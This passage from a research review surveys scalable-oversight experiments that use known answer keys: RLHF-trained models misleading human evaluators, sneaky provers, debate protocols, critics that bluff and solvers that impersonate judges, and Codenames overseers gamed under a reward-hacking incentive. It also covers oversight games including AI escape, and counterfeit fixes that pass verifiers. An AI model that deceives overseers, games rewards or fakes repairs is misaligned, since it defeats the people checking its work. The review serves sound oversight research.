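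However, the checker only verifies a proof of the formal statement, which a person or a model had to translate from ordinary language. It cannot check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. For example, a student might claim that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result. This is false, since 3 − 5 = −2. But a careless translation, "for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, *a* − *b* ≥ 0", is true in Lean and has a one-line proof, because Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers to stop at zero, so that 3 − 5 = 0.

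A translation can also go wrong by including assumptions that contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it.

An oversight experiment that uses a proof checker has to separate whether the proof is valid, which the checker settles, from whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Judging the match requires a reader who understands both, and that reader might need help. If the researchers treat a pass as proof that the model solved the original problem, they will mark an overseer wrong for noticing that the formal statement mistranslates it.

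A failed proof is also little evidence against the theorem, which might be true and have a different proof. To record a claim as false, researchers need a proof of its negation. Wrong answers are easier to identify in coding experiments, because a failed test is enough to show that a program is wrong.

### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, makes the model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The study is still useful for comparing answer keys because it used two tasks whose keys come from different sources.

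In one task, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. In the other, based on the APPS dataset, it writes a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. People evaluated outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They could read the passage in the reading task, and they could write tests and run the code in the programming task.

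| | QuALITY | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer key | Three to five readers with no time limit | A test suite, averaging 34 tests |
| Evaluators | 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions | 10 students experienced in Python |
| Time for each evaluation | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 47.9% |
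| Increase | 24.1 percentage points | 18.3 percentage points |

Wen and colleagues write these increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but they are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often on both tasks. The paper's "false positive rate" is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve, not the rate of false alarms. The detection rate therefore fell from 59% to 35% on QuALITY and from 70% to 52% on APPS. Both rates come from questions that the model got wrong before and after training.

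The models barely improved at either task, yet evaluators approved their outputs more often, by 6 percentage points on QuALITY and 14 on APPS. Evaluators put in at least as much effort on APPS, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

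For QuALITY, the reward came from a model that imitated human evaluations of answers and arguments. A second version used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and produced a similar increase of 23.5 points. For APPS, there were too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model on them. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the suite.

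This makes the APPS result less surprising. The model learned to pass simple tests, and its evaluators relied on such tests to judge its work. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full suite, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full suite. The trained model's programs were also harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators depended even more on their tests.

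#### What the two keys add to each other

The QuALITY key can be wrong where its readers misread a passage, and the APPS key can be wrong where its tests miss a bug. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a write-up of later debate experiments, describes abandoning APPS because its labels were too unreliable. Misreadings and missed bugs have little in common, so they are unlikely to explain an increase that appeared on both tasks.

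The answer keys also differ in how far they could go beyond human judgment. On QuALITY, the evaluators differ from the people who made the key only in having a time limit. A test suite can catch an error that a programmer would miss even after days of reading the code, although someone still has to choose inputs that expose it.

The study can't show that one kind of answer key leads to larger increases than the other, because the 24-point and 18-point figures come from different tasks, evaluators, time limits and rewards.

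### Training a model to write solutions people can check

Wen and colleagues kept the full answer key out of training except in that one control. Kirchner and colleagues based their training method on known answers. The method was meant to make a model's solutions easier to check.

Researchers first trained a model only to reach the right final answer on grade-school mathematics problems. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from the original model.

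The prover-verifier game alternates between training a small verifier and a larger prover, which plays both the helpful and the sneaky role. The two train on different problems. In each round, the verifier trains on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, labeled using the known final answers, and learns to score the right ones higher. The prover then writes a batch of solutions in its assigned role, and the verifier scores them.

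The prover's reward combines that score with the answer key. If a solution scores 0.8 above the average for its batch, the reward is:

| Prover's role | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, whatever its answer. For the rest, the answer key determines whether the prover gains or loses, and the verifier determines how much. Without the key, the researchers could not tell whether a sneaky prover had fooled the verifier or solved the problem.

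In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. A sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100. The correct answer is three gallons and $75 each. The rest of the solution is sound, and a hurried reader could easily miss the error.

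The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. The main experiment used a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't judge the solutions at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They acknowledge that better training settings might have helped in both cases.

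The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's. It solved substantially more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest the loss might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for human readers.

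The evidence about the helpful prover comes from nearly 16,000 judgments by 75 contractors. Kirchner and colleagues also report that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but this result comes from a pilot they describe as potentially flawed. Its ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they may have become tired or changed how they worked.

The question also did not match the answer key. The contractors had to judge whether the solution was correct, but the program graded only its final answer. A contractor who rejected a solution for a faulty step, when its final answer was right, would have followed the instructions and still lost a point.

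The method needs a known answer for every training problem. To use it where no answers are known, developers would have to hope that a model trained to be clear about school mathematics would also be clear about other subjects, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight protocol, meaning the rules by which AI systems and a judge interact. In their example, a judge who always believes the answer an AI system picks will nearly always be right if the system is honest and capable, even though nobody is overseeing it. They propose measuring how much better a system does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood.

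Because the researchers know the right answer, they can run the protocol twice on the same question. In one run they instruct the system to argue for the right answer, and in the other for a wrong one. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer in the first run, and *p*𝒻 the probability that it gives the wrong answer in the second. The agent score difference (ASD) is:

ASD = log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻

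If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. If they were swapped, the ASD would be about −0.29 and lying would score higher. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so that protocol correctly gets an ASD of zero.

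The logarithmic version depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A judge who believed the truthful system with probability 0.08 and the lying one with probability 0.06 would also have an ASD of 0.29, despite rejecting nearly everything. The measure describes the system's incentive to be honest, which a judge can provide while being wrong most of the time.

A probability of zero would make the logarithm infinite, so Sudhir and colleagues used another scoring rule, the Brier score, in their experiments. Their formula simplifies to 2(*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻), which ranges from −2 to 2 and gives 0.4 in the first example. They tested several protocols on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. A model wrote plausible wrong answers, and GPT-4o mini acted as the judge.

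| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) |
|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| The judge questions one advocate (consultancy) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| The judge reads a debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Consultancy did badly because the advocate was very persuasive whichever side it argued. Earlier debate experiments often used consultancy as their baseline, which makes it easier for debate to look good. Debate's advantage over a judge working alone was under 0.2 on a scale four points wide, and that result comes from one judge model and easy problems.

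The deception in these tests was also staged, since the researchers told the systems to lie. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models imitating a dishonest system reasonably well. They suggest trying harder mathematics next, where debaters might use formal verification.

### Debate experiments in 2026

Elasky and colleagues used a fairer version of consultancy, in which the model defends an answer it chose. In their debates, a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer also addressed the judge. They measured how much adding the critic improved the judge's average F1 score for five pairs of models.

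| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with debate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first figure fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even where debate helped. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

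Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge worked through the answer itself in at least two-thirds of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in less than a third when there was one, when it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead. Neither requirement was met in the two pairs where debate didn't help, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

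Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which is consistent with Sudhir and colleagues' finding that longer debates did no better than shorter ones. One independent critique may be enough for judging a finished answer.

#### Debates without a program to settle them

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair.

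Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy gave no improvement. The starting figure is below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. Even 57.6% is not far above chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

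The kind of task may explain why AI judges gained more in some of the code and puzzle experiments. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace the program to check, whereas a judge reading a dispute about American aviation policy in the 1970s mostly has to decide whom to believe. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and baselines.

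#### Using debate for training

The models in these experiments were not learning from the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues instead trained the solver on those verdicts, with and without a critic. The critic was the same model in another role, and its reward rose whenever the judge rejected the solution.

Without the critic, the judge's approval rose while the solver's accuracy eventually fell, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' results with people. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

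With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver kept its accuracy. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the answer checker supplied the reward directly. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and the 77.3% comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

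Debate worked this well only after the researchers imposed limits of 50 to 150 words on critiques. Without limits, critics won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques. But the limits also prevented critics from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that current models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

In another test, they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. Critics then began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including when training with a weak judge, even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues used debate to grade finished answers.

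Finally, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

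## Puzzles, games and simulated worlds with known answers

Collections of mathematics and programming problems are limited in size because someone had to write each problem along with its answer or tests. A program that generates tasks can produce as many as an experiment needs and record the exact answer to each. Researchers can also control the difficulty, for example by adding digits to an addition problem while keeping everything else about the task the same. They can write the overseer as a program too, which lets them choose what mistakes it makes.

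### Early puzzle experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used generated puzzles to test iterated amplification. In this method, an overseer who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier ones, has copies of the model answer them, and combines the replies. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so it can help the overseer answer slightly harder questions.

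In one of their five puzzles, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to say where an item ends up after a given number of moves. To find where item 5 ends up after 40 moves, the overseer asks the model where it is after 20. If the reply is 17, the overseer asks where item 17 ends up after 20 moves and passes on the answer, so the overseer never has to follow a long chain of moves. The other puzzles include finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable from a list of definitions.

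A short program acted as the overseer. The puzzles started at size 8 and grew toward 64 whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

An ordinary program can solve all five puzzles, but Christiano and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the amplified model's training, apart from simple facts such as the result of a single move. They used the answers to test that model and to train a second model for comparison. The amplified model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Learning to split a question is easier than learning to answer it, so the amplified model needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the overseer program per puzzle, while the second model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

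This worked because the researchers chose puzzles they could write a splitting rule for. They acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up real problems in the same way. They hope, for example, that two designs for a public transit system could be compared by asking separately about cost, usefulness and risk, but they did not try it.

#### Recognizing an error and explaining it

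To study critics, Saunders and colleagues used the six-digit addition and logic puzzles described earlier, along with a task in which models put words in alphabetical order. A valid criticism of an alphabetized list identified a missing word, an extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order. They also used reading questions from an existing collection. They adjusted settings such as the number of digits until each task was difficult but possible for most of their models.

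The puzzles tested whether a model that can tell an answer is wrong can also point out the error. If it can't, the model detects flaws that it doesn't report to the overseer. A program judged both the answers and the criticisms on the puzzles, whereas when Saunders and colleagues studied the same question on summaries of texts, they had to rely on people, who can miss errors.

For each question, a model wrote two answers, and the researchers tested two ways of choosing between them. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a specific criticism of each answer, and the program checked it. The estimates worked better on the logic puzzles, so the models recognized errors there that they could not explain, while the criticisms worked better on addition and the reading questions. The gap between the two methods showed no consistent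 trend as models got larger.

Criticisms had one advantage in this comparison because the program discarded invalid ones, so a model wasn't penalized for wrongly guessing at an error. Even so, the opposite results on addition and logic suggest that researchers should be cautious about generalizing from one puzzle to another, let alone from puzzles to real work.

#### Logic puzzles in a debate experiment

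*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, one of which used generated logic puzzles from the PrOntoQA collection. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Fae is a cat", asks whether a conclusion follows, and comes with a correct chain of reasoning. The researchers made an incorrect chain by swapping "is" and "is not". Two copies of the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro defended one chain each, and a judge model chose between them.

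PrOntoQA was one of five text tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On these tasks as a group, debate gave the most relevant weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

The generated puzzles were more useful for finding out why debates failed. The researchers read 12 debates about PrOntoQA puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. They also read 12 failed debates from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. In six of those, the question itself was ambiguous, so the judge was less clearly at fault.

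However, swapping "is" and "is not" is a crude way to make a wrong argument. If the altered chain begins with "Fae is not a cat", a judge can reject it by checking that statement against the list of facts, without following the reasoning.

### An overseer with flaws chosen in advance

In the experiments described so far, researchers had little control over how the overseer went wrong. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers chose the overseer's flaws, using a simplified version of the party game Codenames.

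The game has six good words and four bad words. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a guesser picks words in order of their similarity to the clue until it picks a bad one. The model's true score is the number of good words picked. For example, if the clue is "water" and the guesser picks "river" and "boat", which are good, and then "ice", which is bad, the true score is 2.

The guesser is a fixed program that measures the similarity between words, so the true score is exact. The overseer is also a program. It has to predict the score by finding the bad word closest to the clue and counting the good words that are closer still. The researchers gave it one of three flaws:

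- A lazy overseer ignores two of the six good words, so it sometimes underestimates the score.
- A negligent overseer ignores two of the four bad words. If it overlooks "ice", it may give the clue a score of 5.
- A biased overseer looks at every word but treats two of the bad words as only half as similar to the clue as they are.

They then compared three ways of training the model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In the basic method, the overseer scores the clue alone. In consultancy, the model lists the good words that it expects the guesser to pick, and the overseer checks only those words against the bad ones. In the critique method, a second model also raises up to three objections, each a claim that the guesser will pick a certain bad word before one of the listed words. The overseer only has to decide whether any objection is correct.

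The researchers also trained models with an added reward for fooling the overseer, given for clues that the flawed overseer scored higher than an overseer without the flaw would. Without this incentive, a method might look safe only because the model never happened to find a way to cheat.

The table shows the average true score over 4,096 test games, without and then with this incentive:

| Overseer's flaw | Overseer alone | Consultancy | Critiques |
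|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

The biased overseer working alone overestimated the model's performance the most, which is the error that matters most for safety. It put the average score at 4.26 when the true score was 2.69. With the incentive to cheat, its estimate fell only to 3.94, while the true score fell to 1.46. The negligent overseer working alone was almost as easy to fool.

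Consultancy fully compensated for laziness, and critiques fully compensated for both laziness and negligence. An overseer that no longer has to search through the good words can't be lazy about it, so the lazy and flawless overseers behave identically and have the same figures in the table. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from the way they wrote the program.

The experiment also found that, even with a flawless overseer, the models trained with consultancy and critiques scored slightly lower and needed more computation. But the overseer made fewer comparisons per clue, averaging 9.0 when working alone, 4.5 with consultancy and 2.3 with critiques.

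Neither method corrected the bias, because the overseer still made the final comparison between words. The researchers suggest that several overseers might do better if their biases differ. Carro and colleagues have since introduced debate protocols with several judges for a similar reason, citing evidence that groups can judge more accurately than individuals.

#### Critics that cannot mislead

A reader of *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* pointed out that the game is unusually favorable to critics. The best objection always names the bad word closest to the clue, which also determines the true score. A critic therefore can't invent an objection more convincing than the truth. By contrast, critics in the mathematics experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in 2026 learned to bluff when the judge was weak.

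The reader suggested adding neutral words that a critic could pass off as bad ones. An overseer without time to check every word might then reject good clues. The success of critiques in Codenames is evidence that they help overseers who overlook things, but until someone tries this change, it remains unknown whether they help when a critic can deceive the overseer.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) build detectable opportunities to cheat into AI agents' environments. Earlier studies mostly looked for cheating by inspecting records of what agents had done. Here, as in Codenames, the design of the task lets researchers measure cheating directly.

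### Overseers against stronger opponents

The Codenames researchers varied the overseer's flaws, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the capability gap, the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. In this study, language models played four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to get past it.

They rated the players with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

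*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points below the other wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, because a model may be better at deceiving than at detecting deception. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

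They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise with general ability, then level off once the model plays perfectly. They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models that discovered this strategy could not improve further, so the ratings leveled off as expected.

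#### Overseeing in stages

Engels and colleagues then asked whether a series of overseers could bridge a large gap in capability. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeded, the stronger model would become the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage.

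Suppose the system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and each of those points adds one point to a player's rating in the game, in either role. If the rules favor neither side, the overseer has a 9% chance of success. Adding a model halfway between them creates two contests, each with a 200-point gap and a 24% chance that its overseer wins. The chance of winning both is only about 6%, so the extra stage lowers the overall chance of success.

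If the rules give the overseer a 400-point head start, a single contest is even and the chance of success is 50%. With the model in the middle, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each of two contests, which gives a 76% chance of winning each one and a 58% chance of winning both. Adding a stage can therefore help when the game already favors the overseer.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate the chance of success for a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of stages for each game:

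| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company's control | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fell as the gap grew. In Mafia, stronger models were better in both roles, but overseers improved faster than their opponents. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were better overseers but hardly any better as opponents. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight methods like these, in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more than its opponent from greater ability.

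#### Why the results differ so much

The 51.7% for Debate is less than two points above chance, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. An overseer who plays randomly in the other games almost never wins, so the roughly fivefold difference in success rates overstates how much more reliable oversight by debate is. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this floor, the estimate for Debate settles at about 50% as the gap grows.

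The estimates also go beyond the data. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. To estimate success at a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues had to assume that the trends continued in a straight line. They tested only single contests, and simulated dishonest systems by telling models to act dishonestly. Chatbot Arena ratings are based on which answers users prefer, so they are an imperfect measure of general ability.

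Another weakness of Wargames is that its rules don't determine whether the AI escaped. The two players submit lists of actions, and another language model, the narrator, turns them into a story and gives the result after five rounds. In 12% of the stories, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, a character from a chatbot website. The kinds of stories the narrator tends to write may partly explain why a stronger opponent didn't win more often. In Mafia, by contrast, a program assigns the secret role before play begins.

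The spread between the games shows that a capability gap alone can't predict how well oversight will work. The result also depends on how often an overseer succeeds by chance, which side benefits more from ability, and who or what decides the winner. A developer couldn't apply the 9.4% or the 51.7% to a new task, such as reviewing an AI system's research, without knowing how that task compares on each of these points.

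### Simulated networks of claims

Even a carefully designed game can only test an oversight method with players that already exist. To learn how the method would work on problems far beyond current models, researchers have to extrapolate from smaller problems or prove results about the method.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a set of debate rules with mathematical guarantees that hold even in the worst case. But the guarantees apply only to "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those whose answer doesn't change much when the judgments it depends on contain small errors. It can be difficult to tell whether a real research question is stable in this sense.

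A 2026 proposal called synthetic scalable oversight is intended as a middle way. Its developers generate artificial networks of claims, of any size, and train very small AI agents to act within them. The agents don't need to understand language, because each claim is only a point in the network with a hidden truth value. The developers have built a version for mathematics that works in four steps.

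They first decide what the network represents. In the mathematical version, each point is a theorem that is either true or false. Links show how much proving one theorem would help prove another. Some theorems are targets that the agents should try to settle. An agent sees only a few theorems at a time. It can attempt a proof, suggest a new theorem, estimate whether a theorem is true, or share what it has found.

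The developers next generate random networks using a standard method that adds points one by one and tends to link each new point to those that already have many links. This creates a few central theorems and many minor ones. They then randomly assign truth values and link strengths, following rules that keep these consistent with each other.

They then train the agents by reinforcement learning. The agents' networks have fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, so dozens of training runs take minutes on eight graphics processors. Training language models for the same number of comparisons would take far more computing power.

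Finally, a search program looks for the best reward rule. The rule is a tiny neural network with fewer than 500 parameters. Its inputs include which agent proved a theorem and what signals the agents have sent each other, and it determines each agent's reward. The search program tries a rule, trains agents under it, measures how quickly they settle the targets, and uses the results to choose new rules to try.

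The program tried about 4,000 rules and found one that beat three designed by people: a shared reward for settling a target, a prediction market, and a payment for proving anything. The developers warn that it may be hard to understand how the winning rule works.

This is the only part of the proposal the developers have tested, and it concerns cooperation rather than oversight. The simulation determines whether a proof attempt succeeds, so there is no judge for an agent to deceive. They also haven't tried using the trained agents to direct real language models working on real mathematics.

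#### A debate with five claims

The developers also describe how they could simulate debates but have not yet done so. The network would contain every claim relevant to a question, and its links would represent how strongly the judge thinks one claim bears on another. Two debaters would take turns revealing claims. The judge would reach a verdict based only on the claims revealed, and the experimenters would compare it with the verdict the judge would have reached after seeing the whole network.

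For example, take a network of five claims. The question is whether the claim "a new bus route will pay for itself" is true, and the judge begins with even odds. The other four claims are arguments that the judge accepts as soon as someone raises them:

- The route serves a large hospital that has no other bus. This multiplies the odds of success by 6.
- Fuel is becoming more expensive. This divides the odds by 3.
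- Most of the hospital's staff live within walking distance. This also divides the odds by 3.
- The company would have to build a new depot. This divides the odds by 3 again.

With all five claims in view, the odds are 6 / 27, or 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%. This is the answer key. In a short debate, the judge sees less:

| Arguments the judge has seen | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
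| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Hospital, fuel | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Hospital, fuel, walking distance | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| All four | 2 to 9 | 18% |

If each debater can make only one argument, the judge decides that the route will probably pay for itself, and the debater defending the wrong side wins even though neither has lied. This happens because the case against the route consists of several moderate arguments, and the judge hears only one of them. A second argument against the route is enough to correct the verdict, though the judge is still less certain than the answer key warrants.

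If instead the depot alone divided the odds by 27 and the other two objections made no difference, a debate with one argument on each side would give exactly the right answer, 18%. The only difference between the two cases is how the evidence is distributed over the network. A simulation could therefore make short debates look excellent or useless, depending on what kind of network the researchers generate.

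The answer key in this example records what the judge would conclude after hearing everything, which isn't necessarily the truth. If the judge gives the hospital far too much weight, the answer key contains the same mistake. Simulated debates of this kind could show whether a method helps a judge who has missed an argument, but not whether it helps one who misjudges an argument, as the biased overseer does in the Codenames experiment.

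The developers propose two more ambitious versions. In one, the search program would look for debate rules that bring the final verdict as close as possible to the answer key. In the other, some points in the network would be experiments that cost money to run. Agents would argue about which experiments to run and have to predict the results of others.

#### Can simulation avoid extrapolation?

The proposal's main attraction is that it can simulate problems larger than any that people or current models can solve. Researchers can see whether a method that works on small networks fails on large ones, instead of assuming that it will keep working.

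Simulated networks support conclusions about real problems only if they resemble real networks. The developers call achieving this resemblance both the most important part of the method and the hardest. One source of data is mathlib, a large library of theorems proved in Lean. Its contributors leave out useless theorems and usually keep only one proof of each result, so a simulation based on mathlib alone would contain too few dead ends. A rule that rewarded agents for proving anything would look better than it should, because almost every theorem in the simulation would be worth proving.

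The developers also suggest asking language models to list claims related to a question and describe how the claims are connected. Weaker models probably produce more irrelevant ideas than stronger ones, so researchers could compare the two and extrapolate to ideas too irrelevant for even a weak model to mention. This might supply the missing dead ends, but only by extrapolation. It can't supply the arguments that a superhuman system would produce and current models would not, which matter most for overseeing such a system.

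The proposal still requires extrapolation, but researchers now assume that large real problems have the same statistical pattern as their simulated ones, instead of assuming that a method will keep working as problems grow. That may be an improvement, because they can vary the pattern and see whether the results change. If a set of debate rules fails on large networks of many kinds, researchers have reason to distrust it even if none of the networks is quite realistic. Success is harder to interpret, because the real network might be of a kind they didn't try.

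The developers say the most important next step is to check whether simulated debates rank sets of rules in the same order as debates between real language models. The check would require questions with known answers. Agreement would show that the simulation is realistic at sizes where researchers can already measure the result directly, but they would still have no such check for the much larger networks the method is meant for.

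## How built-in answer keys go wrong

A constructed answer key can be wrong because it records more than the researchers know for certain. A researcher who changes `age >= 18` to `age > 18` knows that the line has changed, but the key records that the changed program is wrong and the original right. A researcher who runs a test suite knows that the program passed, but the key records that the program is correct.

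### Checkers that accept wrong work

A programmatic verifier can only check what it observes, so wrong work can get through. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) measured how much. The benchmark contains 33 real defects in software that steers a mobile robot. An AI model proposes a repair, and the verifier runs the robot with the repaired software through simulated missions, three times each. It checks measurements such as the robot's speed, its distance from the goal and whether it hit anything.

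Tuzikov wrote a fake repair for each of the 11 defects then in the benchmark. Each one stopped the visible failure without fixing its cause, and the verifier accepted all 11. It also accepted five genuine repairs, so a trial with only genuine repairs would have shown no errors.

In one case, the software crashed if someone changed a certain setting to zero, because it later divided by that value. The proper repair replaces an unsafe value with a safe one. The counterfeit reported the change as successful but stored the new value where no other code would read it. This prevented the crash, but nobody could change the setting any more. The verifier could not detect the problem because the setting did not visibly affect how the robot moved in the simulation.

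Part of the problem was how the verifier used its measurements. It required each run to fall within a range based on the reference repair. Tuzikov also tried a statistical test of whether the candidate's runs and the reference runs came from the same distribution. The test rejected four counterfeits and no genuine repairs. With a looser threshold, it rejected seven counterfeits but also one genuine repair. If a counterfeit leaves every measurement unchanged, no rule can catch it without additional measurements, such as which setting the robot is actually using.

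For 10 of the first 15 defects, an early version of the verifier checked only that the robot didn't collide with anything, so a robot that never moved would pass. One model used this trick without being prompted to. Tuzikov then added checks that the repaired robot can still do what it could do before.

Ordinary test suites also let wrong work through. SWE-Bench Verified checks each proposed fix with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 fixes from 30 leading agents that had passed, then wrote more demanding tests, which rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. One task required a program to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The developers had only tested a password that was already text, so 25 fixes passed without converting anything. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another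 task in the benchmark whose tests check one function's output but never run a second function that the fix should also have changed.

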